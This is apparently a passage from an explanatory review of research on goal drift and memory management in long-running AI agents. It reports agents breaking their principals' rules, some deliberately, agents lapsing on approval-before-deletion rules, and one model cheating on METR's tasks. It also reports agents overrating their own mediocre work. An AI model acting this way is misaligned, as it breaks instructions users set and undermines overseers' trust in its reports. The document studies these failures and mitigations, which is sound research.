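D_t = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A_t − M_t) / B_t

A_t is the money in stocks that serve the goal, M_t is the money in stocks that do not, and B_t is the total budget. If a portfolio has 80% of the budget in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones, (A_t − M_t)/B_t is 0.6, so the score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. An agent that corrects its mistakes can bring its score back to zero.

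A strongly worded prompt set profit as the goal, and each experiment used ten seeds. Over 30 quarters of pressure, GPT-4o mini drifted, but drift in all the newer models stayed at zero apart from small fluctuations. Menon and colleagues then had each newer model continue a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, for ten more quarters under pressure.

In a separate test of goal reversal, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters. The researchers then edited the system prompt to ask for low emissions, without announcing the change in a new message. The table summarises both experiments.

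| Model | After taking over the drifted run | After the edit to its own goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returns to the goal | Adopts the new goal |
| GPT-5 mini | Returns to the goal | Adopts the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Usually identifies the goal, pursues it poorly | Adopts the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Usually identifies the goal, pursues it poorly | Mostly adopts the new goal |
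| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Drifts further | Adopts the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Adopts some of the drift | Keeps to the old goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Drifts further | Keeps to the old goal |

Models that resisted outside pressure could still drift when given a misleading history. When models took over from GPT-4o mini after it completed a goal-switching run with a 32-quarter first phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. When the first phase lasted 16 quarters, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning did so too.

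Forgetting doesn't explain most of these results well. In the goal-switching runs, most models identified the right goal and spent each new quarterly budget on the right stocks, but didn't sell the wrong stocks they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt required the agent to use its whole budget, including existing holdings. When they removed that requirement in the pressure test, GPT-5 mini no longer returned fully to the goal. Some of the measured drift may therefore come from uncertainty about what the instruction covered.

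The new agent inherits a portfolio as well as the text. To separate their effects, an experiment would have to give the agent the same portfolio with a clean history, much as Pakhomov and colleagues varied a database and its record independently.

The same models recovered better in a simulated emergency room. The agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in a queue, while messages and patient deaths pushed it to rank patients by medical need. The drift score was the share of patient pairs in the wrong order. Across five seeds, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift after taking over a drifted run. Menon and colleagues suspect that the models recovered better because the task is simpler, since the agent only has to sort a list. They suggest that differences in run length or the models' own values could also have played a part.

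Another experiment tested whether models that resist drift do so because they generally rank the system prompt above user messages. Agents received the profit goal in the system prompt, then a user message asking for low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, although it was among the worst at resisting inherited drift. The Gemini models usually followed the user, despite doing well in the goal-reversal test. How closely a model followed the system prompt was therefore a poor predictor of how well it resisted drift.

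### When an instruction conflicts with a trained value

If an agent drops a goal because something else outweighs it, the direction of the conflict should matter. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested this on OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. They wrote a rule in a project file that OpenCode inserts into the system prompt. The agent then worked through twelve programming requests in random order, ten times for each setting.

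Each rule favoured one value over another. In one version, the agent had to export user records with names and other personal details, under an authorised data agreement. In the reverse version, it had to anonymise them. The code contained comments with arguments against whichever rule applied, ranging from a colleague's casual tip to a notice that outside auditors had found a critical breach of privacy law.

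GPT-5 mini broke the rule to export personal details almost every time there were such comments, and almost never without them. Under the opposite rule, it kept records anonymous despite comments in favour of richer data. In another pair, the rule required a fast method of checking logins and the comments argued for a more secure one. GPT-5 mini's violation rate rose from zero to 100% by the ninth request. The requests came in random order, so harder requests at the end cannot explain the rise.

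An agent that had only forgotten its instructions would have no reason to err mainly towards privacy and security. This bias depends on the model, however. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar bias in two of the three pairs, but Grok Code Fast 1 did not, and its clearest drift was away from privacy.

Saebo and colleagues counted rule violations with a program that searched the code for set patterns, and separately asked Gemini 3 Flash to identify deliberate ones. One rule told the agent to write passwords directly into the code for convenience. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke this rule more often as the session went on, even without comments against it, but Gemini found no sign that the violations were deliberate. The models may have slipped back into the usual practice of keeping passwords out of code.

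Some of the deliberate violations look reasonable. An agent that reads an urgent legal notice has learned something its user may not have known when writing the rule. Stopping to ask would often be the best response, but the test required the agent to either follow the rule or break it.

### Rules that lapse without any pressure

Agents also lapse in experiments with no competing goal. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, studied a case much like the inbox example. After many unrelated exchanges, the user asks the agent to resume cleaning the inbox, without repeating the condition that it must get approval before deleting anything. Nobody has revoked the condition, and nothing in the conversation conflicts with it.

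The benchmark has 103 such scenarios in six areas of tool use. Each appears with a short or a long history, and the safety rule is either repeated in the current request or appears only earlier in the conversation. The table shows how often models completed the task but broke the rule, averaged over five repetitions.

| Model | Short history, rule repeated | Short history, rule only in earlier text | Long history, rule repeated | Long history, rule only in earlier text |
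|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |

Neither a long history nor an unrepeated rule alone increased GPT-5.5's violations, but together they made violations twelve times as common. This is the best evidence here that agents ignore instructions they could still use. However, after a long series of other tasks, a model could assume that the old condition belonged to a finished job, which may explain part of the effect. In either case, the mistake would be serious if the user could not undo the action.

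In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) reports that Mistral Large 3's compliance with a rule against bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16. Gamage presents this as evidence of a general difference between prohibitions, which fade, and requirements, which last, but the figure covers only one prohibition in one model.

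In each trial, a model investigated a fault in a web application. At turn 2 it read a file with eight rules about the form of its answers. After a few specific requests, the user mostly told it to continue. At one of six points between turns 5 and 25, the user asked for a detailed summary of the incident, and a program checked the summary against the rules. The table shows how often Mistral complied, with 30 trials at each point.

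| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| No headers | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Never write "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with an audit mark | 100% | 93% | 100% |

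Compliance fell sharply for two of the five prohibitions, slightly for one, and hardly at all for the other two. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the bullet-point rule fell from 60% to 10%, but the model also left the required audit mark out of more than half of its answers. Gemma 4 followed every rule at every depth. Gamage had data on each rule only for these models and for Nemotron, whose results were erratic.

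The contexts never exceeded about 35,000 tokens, so the harness did not have to delete the rules. Gamage attributes the decline to attention spreading over more text, but adding text did not consistently hasten it. When Gamage added about 10,000 tokens of tool descriptions, Mistral's compliance was lower only at turn 5 (50%). It was 43% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, no worse than without the descriptions.

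The model could also be imitating its earlier answers, which would explain the pattern at least as well. Answers that use bullet points or include the incident number stay in the history as examples of doing so, but obeying a prohibition leaves no such visible example. Gamage acknowledges this possibility and suggests testing it by giving the model an artificial history with no violations. It is also untested whether more serious prohibitions, such as a ban on revealing passwords, would fade in the same way.

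The number of active rules also matters. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested models in 50-turn conversations. When the user added or replaced rules at random points, performance fell by an average of 27% between the first turn and the last. Models did worse when rules accumulated one by one than when the user gave them all at the start. When new rules replaced old ones, performance tended to return to its initial level, so the length of the conversation cannot be the only cause.

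### Does drift level off?

The rising violations in these tests suggest that an agent gets steadily worse as it goes on. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue instead that drift settles at a stable level. They measure it by comparing a model with a stronger one, GPT-4.1, that reads the same conversation. At turn t, the tested model assigns probabilities q_t to possible next tokens and GPT-4.1 assigns probabilities p_t. Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure that is zero when two distributions are identical:

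D_t = KL(q_t ‖ p_t)

They describe its change from turn to turn as

D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + η_t − δ_t

Here g_t is the systematic change, which depends on the current drift, η_t is random noise, and δ_t is the effect of any reminder. If each turn adds 2 units of drift but removes 20% of the existing drift, then g = 2 − 0.2D, and drift rises towards 10, where the two effects cancel out. If reminders remove another 0.5 units per turn on average, drift settles at 7.5.

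Dongre and colleagues measured drift in two kinds of conversation. In one, a model rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules, such as a formal tone and exactly three bullet points, while the user increasingly asked for a more casual style. In the other, the model played a customer with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Drift did not keep growing in either. In the customer conversations, the researchers also repeated the goal at turns 4 and 7, and had another model rate how well the replies fitted the goal on a scale from 1 to 5.

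| Model | Drift | Drift with reminders | Rating | Rating with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

The reminders reduced drift by 6% to 12% and raised the ratings by 16% to 27%, but most of the measured difference from GPT-4.1 remained. Some of that difference is unrelated to forgetting, because a small model's wording would differ from GPT-4.1's even if it followed the goal perfectly.

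The evidence that drift settles at an equilibrium is weaker than the evidence that reminders reduce drift. Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line, ΔD = a + bD, to the change in drift at each turn, where D is the current drift. A negative b means that drift tends to fall when it is high, and the equilibrium is −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, the equilibrium is 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them. For the 70B model, it rises from 14.8 without reminders to 15.7 with them, although Dongre and colleagues report a consistent downward shift.

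The slope b can be negative without any force that restores the goal. If drift varied at random around a fixed average, a lower value would usually follow an unusually high one, and b would be about −1. The fitted values for the 70B model are −1.05 and −1.01. For the 8B model with reminders, b is −2.44. Taken literally, this means that every deviation would change direction and grow by 44% each turn rather than settle. It is still true that drift did not build up over these conversations.

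This finding carries over to agents only weakly. The conversations were short, and in the τ-bench test the measured model played the customer, while the tool-using agent's replies were fixed. A customer's badly worded reply does not leave behind a portfolio of wrong stocks or a set of altered files, as an agent's mistake can. Any violation rate also has to level off eventually because it cannot exceed 100%, the rate GPT-5 mini reached in the login test.

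Even a low and stable rate of violations can be too high if a single one does lasting harm. Small risks compound, as they do for ordinary errors. With a 1% risk at each opportunity, the chance of at least one violation in 300 opportunities is 95%. Shen and colleagues therefore propose combining reminders with a check on the agent's actions. Their system stores each safety rule outside the conversation and restores it to the prompt when a related task comes up. A program then checks the actions the agent proposes and can block them. With GPT-5.5, this eliminated the violations in their benchmark.

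### Restating the goal at every step

If agents ignore their goals because the text is far back in the context, they could restate the goal before every action. *StateAct* (Rozanov and Rei, 2024) extends ReAct this way by having the model write the goal and a few facts about its state, such as its location and what it is carrying, before each thought and action. Rozanov and Rei tested every combination of these parts on ALFWorld, WebShop and TextCraft, a crafting game based on Minecraft. The scores are success rates averaged over five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

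| Text before each action | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Thought (ReAct) | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Goal | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| State | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Goal and thought | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| State and thought | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Goal, state and thought (StateAct) | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

On ALFWorld, adding the goal to ReAct raised the score by seven points, and adding the state as well raised it by only one more. On WebShop, adding the goal lowered ReAct's score by eight points. The average gain on ALFWorld comes mostly from one model. Qwen2.5-7B rose 36 points, from 0.10 with ReAct to 0.46 with StateAct, while the other four models rose by an average of only 1.5 points.

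With GPT-3.5, StateAct solved 77% of the ALFWorld tasks and averaged 19.1 steps, while ReAct solved 64% and averaged 31.5. Removing the goal from StateAct raised its average to 20.1, a smaller increase than removing the state (22.5) or the thought (23.8). ReAct solved none of the 24 tasks on which it took 40 to 50 steps, and StateAct solved four of its six. Rozanov and Rei conclude that restating the goal helps most in long runs. But the two sets of tasks were different, and failed runs often continue to the 50-step limit, so long runs include many failures whatever their cause.

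Kim and colleagues' method, ReflAct, has the model reflect on its state "in relation to the task goal" before each action. In a typical reflection, the agent writes that it has found a spray bottle, which brings it closer to placing one on the toilet. On ALFWorld, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 85.1% with ReAct to 93.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 29.1% to 60.5%. Llama-3.1-70B gained only 2.3 points. They then had the 8B model write other kinds of text in place of these reflections.

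| Text before each action | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|
| None | 21.6% |
| Goal | 20.9% |
| State | 28.4% |
| Thought about the next action (ReAct) | 29.1% |
| State and goal | 29.9% |
| State, goal and next action | 39.6% |
| State in relation to the goal (ReflAct) | 60.5% |

This model did no better when it restated the goal than when it wrote nothing, so forgetting the goal was probably not its main problem. When it wrote the state and the goal side by side, it performed as well as ReAct. It improved greatly only when it wrote how the two were related, in effect working out what it had achieved and what remained. Kim and colleagues changed the worked examples in the prompt as well as the instruction, so better examples may account for part of the gain.

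Agents can keep track of their goal throughout a long run and still fall short of it. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had agents using GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 build browser games from specifications of 2,500 to 5,100 words. The runs averaged about 1,000 model calls, and the longest took 14,407. Bai and colleagues conclude from the development logs that the agents rarely lost track of the goal, yet the best agent scored only 64.7 out of 100 in tests of whether its games did what the specifications required. The tasks included no competing goal, so the results do not show how well the agents would have resisted one.

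## Do stronger models remove the problem?

The agents in 3D GameDev Arena rarely lost track of their goals, so at least some of these faults may be disappearing in newer models. People disagree about how far this will go. One side sees degradation as a weakness of particular models. Most models no longer lose facts in the middle of a long text, a million-token window holds well over a thousand ordinary steps, and training on long tasks can teach a model to take notes and recheck its work. On this view, an elaborate harness compensates for a temporary weakness and may limit the next model.

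The other side expects any finite context full of unsorted text to need upkeep from outside. Larger windows also fill up, because users give better agents longer jobs, and no model can recover a fact by reasoning alone once that fact has left its input. The extra room also made new failures possible. A model may rely so heavily on a long history that it neglects what it learned in training, and irrelevant facts or conflicting instructions may distort its answers. Breunig recalls that when Gemini 1.5 introduced a million-token window in 2024, many developers hoped to put everything in the context and let the model sort it out. Breunig expects that giving clear, consistent instructions will remain hard however good models become, since people struggle to do this even with each other.

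The two sides are often arguing about different claims: that agents now finish longer tasks, that their accuracy per step no longer falls as a run gets longer, or, most boldly, that the plain loop, which appends everything to the context, is enough. The first claim can be true without the second, because an agent that makes fewer errors overall will finish longer tasks even if its error rate still climbs during each run. The Towers of Hanoi system that made a million moves without an error did keep its accuracy steady, but it gave every move a fresh, short context, so its success doesn't show that the plain loop is enough.

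### How long the tasks have become

The best-known evidence that agents finish longer tasks is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which an agent succeeds in half its attempts. To estimate it, METR runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve of success against human working time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

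| Model | METR's result | Horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | early 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours, counting cheating as failure |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The last result comes from an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information in reporting that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. This is faster than many specialists expected. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about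 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours.

Individual time-horizon estimates are imprecise. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.6 Sol's result depends mostly on how cheating is scored. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), its horizon rises from 11.3 hours to more than 270 if cheating counts as success. METR (2026) tested the model in a ReAct harness and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested that way.

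The human times are uncertain too, because METR has to estimate many of them. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR has also changed its tasks since early 2025, but a rise from one hour to about forty is much larger than these errors could explain.

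This progress is relevant to memory because the steps in METR's long tasks depend on one another. METR would not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. An agent that lost track of its earlier attempts would do badly at this, so longer horizons are good evidence that agents now keep track better, whether because of the model, the harness or both.

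### Longer tasks without steadier steps

A model can have a longer time horizon even if its accuracy still falls during a run. Suppose a 40-hour task takes 2,400 steps and a single error ruins it. One agent has a constant error rate of 0.029% per step. Another has an error rate that starts near zero and rises steadily to 0.058% at step 2,400. Both have the same time horizon, although only the second degrades.

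| Length of task | Constant error rate | Rising error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 steps | 71% | 84% |
| 2,400 steps | 50% | 50% |
| 4,800 steps | 25% | 6% |

If a new model halved the second agent's error rate at every step, its horizon would grow by about 40%, but the agent would degrade as before. Results at other task lengths reveal the difference in this invented example but not in real data, as Zhao showed, because longer tasks also differ in difficulty.

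The time a task takes a person is also a poor measure of the length of an agent's run. METR notes that agents often need fewer actions than people, since they can write a program in one go and have less to look up. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

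Tests of accuracy within a run give mixed results. Qwen3's thinking models stayed accurate despite planted errors in the running-total task, and several models from late 2026 kept track of long series of room swaps. But GPT-5.5 broke an unrepeated safety rule far more often after a long history. So accuracy can hold up in well-defined tasks when the model reasons before it answers, but these results don't show that it does in open-ended work with tools.

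### What the newest models still get wrong

Hong (November 2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

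METR found a similar gap when it asked models to design AI evaluations that its staff could use. Faisal reports that none of the designs was good enough, but that Claude Opus 5.5 came close, while every model from a year earlier had clearly fallen short.

These failures are real, but they are weak evidence that contexts need outside upkeep. A model that stops at its first attempt may recall everything it has done and still judge it badly. To show that the accumulated text caused the failures, Epoch or METR would have to give the same model the same task with a shorter or better organised history.

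Figures from inside AI companies raise the same difficulty. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own employees' tasks. At an 80% success rate, the horizons on those tasks were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolations for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also responds to objections that the index behind the extrapolations may not be ideal and that some of the tasks may have been impossible.

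Even if Naam is right, the gap is probably due more to unclear instructions and missing background knowledge than to memory. An agent that fails one in five tasks of 10 or 15 minutes often fails before its history grows long. But the comparison limits the first claim. Agents finish much longer tasks when the tasks are well specified and a program can check the result, while the gain in everyday work is much smaller.

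Tests that change how the agent keeps its state, while using the same model, give better evidence for maintaining that state externally. For example, PoS improved results for all three 2026 models it was tested with, though it used many more tokens.

### Harness parts that became unnecessary

The best evidence that stronger models remove the problem comes from developers who have removed parts of their harnesses. In March 2026, Anthropic described a series of harnesses in which Claude models built whole applications without human help. The early version, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to handle what Anthropic calls "context anxiety", in which the model began wrapping up unfinished work as it approached what it took to be the limit of its context window.

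Compaction did not fix this, because the same agent carried on from a shortened history. The harness therefore used context resets, which cleared the window and started a new agent with a structured note on the state of the work and the next steps. This worked, but it complicated the harness and added time and tokens to every run.

The behaviour largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, so Anthropic dropped the resets and ran each agent in one continuous session. With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic could also stop dividing the job into sprints, in which the agent had built one feature at a time.

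| Part of the harness | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context resets | used | dropped | not used |
| One feature at a time | used | used | dropped |
| Automatic compaction | not enough alone | used | used |
| Planner, which turns a short request into a full specification | user wrote the specification | added | kept |
| Evaluator, which tests the application | none | after every sprint | at the end of the build |

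Anthropic first tried a radically simpler harness, but it did not match the original's performance, and it was hard to tell which missing part caused the drop. Anthropic then removed one component at a time to find which ones were unnecessary. Without the planner, the agent started building straight away and produced an application with fewer features, so Anthropic kept the planner.

The evaluator remained in use for the harder parts of a job. In one run, Opus 4.6 built a browser-based music production program. The run took about four hours and cost $124, and the building agent worked coherently for more than two hours without sprints. The evaluator still found that users could not drag clips along the timeline, although the specification required it. After a round of repairs, the record button switched on and off but did not record.

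To notice such gaps, an agent has to compare the whole specification with everything it has done, a kind of problem that Schnabel and colleagues found to be hard. But the agent may also have known about the gaps and judged its work too generously. Anthropic found that agents confidently praise their own mediocre work, and that it is much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of what it has just built.

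This account is based on one engineering team's judgement of a small number of applications and gives no scores for most of the changes. It is still good evidence that some measures were workarounds for one model, but weaker evidence for the plain loop, because compaction remained throughout and the agents passed specifications and criticism to each other in files.

A long horizon in METR's ReAct harness also does not show that an ever-growing context was enough, because a harness can follow ReAct's cycle and still shorten its history, as Codex does.

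### Better notes from better models

Newer models are also better at maintaining their context. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares three models on the BrowseComp search questions with the same compaction setup. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% regardless of its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Later models are better at both searching and summarising, so not all of the gain comes from better summaries. CompAct-Bench, which kept the agent fixed and changed only the summariser, confirms that summary quality varies a great deal.

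The notes that models kept while playing Pokémon show the contrast more clearly. After 14,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was still in the second town and had written 31 files, mostly recording what characters in the game had said. Two were near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had won three gym badges and had ten files sorted into folders. One file listed lessons from its own failures, including the exact stretch of a wall it had found to be solid.

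That last entry saves the agent from testing the wall again, which is the purpose of an explicit belief state. The stronger model was better at keeping notes outside the context, but it still relied on them. This is evidence that the model can take over work from the harness, but not that the work will disappear.

### Training a model to prune its context

Developers can also train this skill directly. Chroma (2026) trained Context-1, a search model built from the open model gpt-oss-20b, to delete search results it no longer needs. Context-1 finds documents in a loop and passes them to a larger model, which answers the question.

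1. The model breaks the question into smaller ones and writes a search query.
2. The harness finds 50 candidate passages by keywords and meaning, ranks them, and returns the best ones up to a token limit. It leaves out every passage that earlier searches have already returned.
3. The harness appends the results, together with a count of the space used, such as 14,203 of 32,768 tokens.
4. The model searches again, looks for an exact pattern, opens a document, or calls a pruning tool with a list of passages. The harness removes the listed passages from the context.
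5. When the model has enough evidence, it returns a ranked list of documents.

Suppose each search returns 4,000 tokens. Eight searches then fill a 32,000-token window, not counting the prompt and the model's own writing. If the model prunes three quarters of each result, the same eight searches take up only 8,000 tokens, and the model can continue. Unlike summarizing, pruning keeps the remaining passages word for word, so it cannot misstate them.

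The model can still prune the wrong passages. The harness excludes earlier results from new searches, so later searches won't return a passage pruned by mistake, though the model could still open the whole document. Chroma's measurements can detect such mistakes because they record both how many of the relevant documents the agent encountered at any point and how many it included in its final list. A large difference means that the agent found evidence and then discarded or overlooked it.

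Chroma trained Context-1 on more than 8,000 artificial search tasks. Training first rewarded it for finding as many relevant documents as possible, then increasingly for leaving out irrelevant ones. During training only, the harness added a message when the context window was filling up, suggesting that the model prune or finish. Context-1 found documents about as well as leading models many times its size, at up to ten times the speed. That comparison covers the whole system, so it does not isolate the benefit of pruning. The harness still counts the tokens, filters out repeats and carries out the deletions.

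Another approach lets the model decide when to summarise. In the search agent of Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025), in *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-Training to Obtain Them*, the context changes by the rule

ctx_{k+1} = ctx_k + y_k + info_k, if the action is a search

ctx_{k+1} = a_k, if the action is a summary

Here y_k is the model's reasoning and action at step k, info_k is the search result, and a_k is the action alone. In the second case, a_k is the text of the summary, which replaces the whole history.

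Jin and colleagues mainly studied which habits make such an agent succeed, and identified four: checking facts against several sources, judging which sources to trust, changing a search that isn't working, and correcting earlier mistakes. They trained two small models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, on runs that showed all four habits, and then used reinforcement learning. On web tasks, this gave a 37.2% relative improvement over reinforcement learning alone. In the first stage, runs that showed the habits worked about as well whether their final answers were right or wrong.

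Reinforcement learning alone did not produce the habits in these small models, so practice on long tasks may not be enough. Selecting only successful runs as examples can even work against error correction. A corrected mistake appeared in 36.2% of randomly chosen web runs from a stronger model, but in 28.0% of runs with a correct answer, presumably because smooth runs contain fewer mistakes to correct.

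### Why developers still keep records outside the window

Cost is one reason for developers not to simply wait for a model that can read its full history. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached text, so carrying a million cached tokens costs as much at each step as reading 100,000 new ones, even if the agent needs only one line.

Filtering can also make a strong model more accurate. When Anthropic let Opus 4.6 write code that filtered tool results before they entered the context, the model's BrowseComp score rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. The plain loop had therefore limited its accuracy. The code may also have helped by processing more pages in one step.

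The evidence thus does not show that the plain loop is enough. In the work described here, developers have removed some measures as models improved and have given the model more control over what to keep, but they have not gone back to a context that only grows.

They still worry that shortening a context means guessing what later steps will need. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a commercial service designed to address this problem. The service stores every event of a run in an append-only log outside the context window. The harness can summarise or trim what the model sees without destroying the original, and it can fetch any part of the log again, such as the events just before a particular action. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event.

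This design keeps the full history as a record, and the context holds a selection from it that can change. Tests by Salle and colleagues suggested that storing the record is not enough by itself. Anthropic deliberately left the method of selection open because it cannot predict what kind of context management future models will need.
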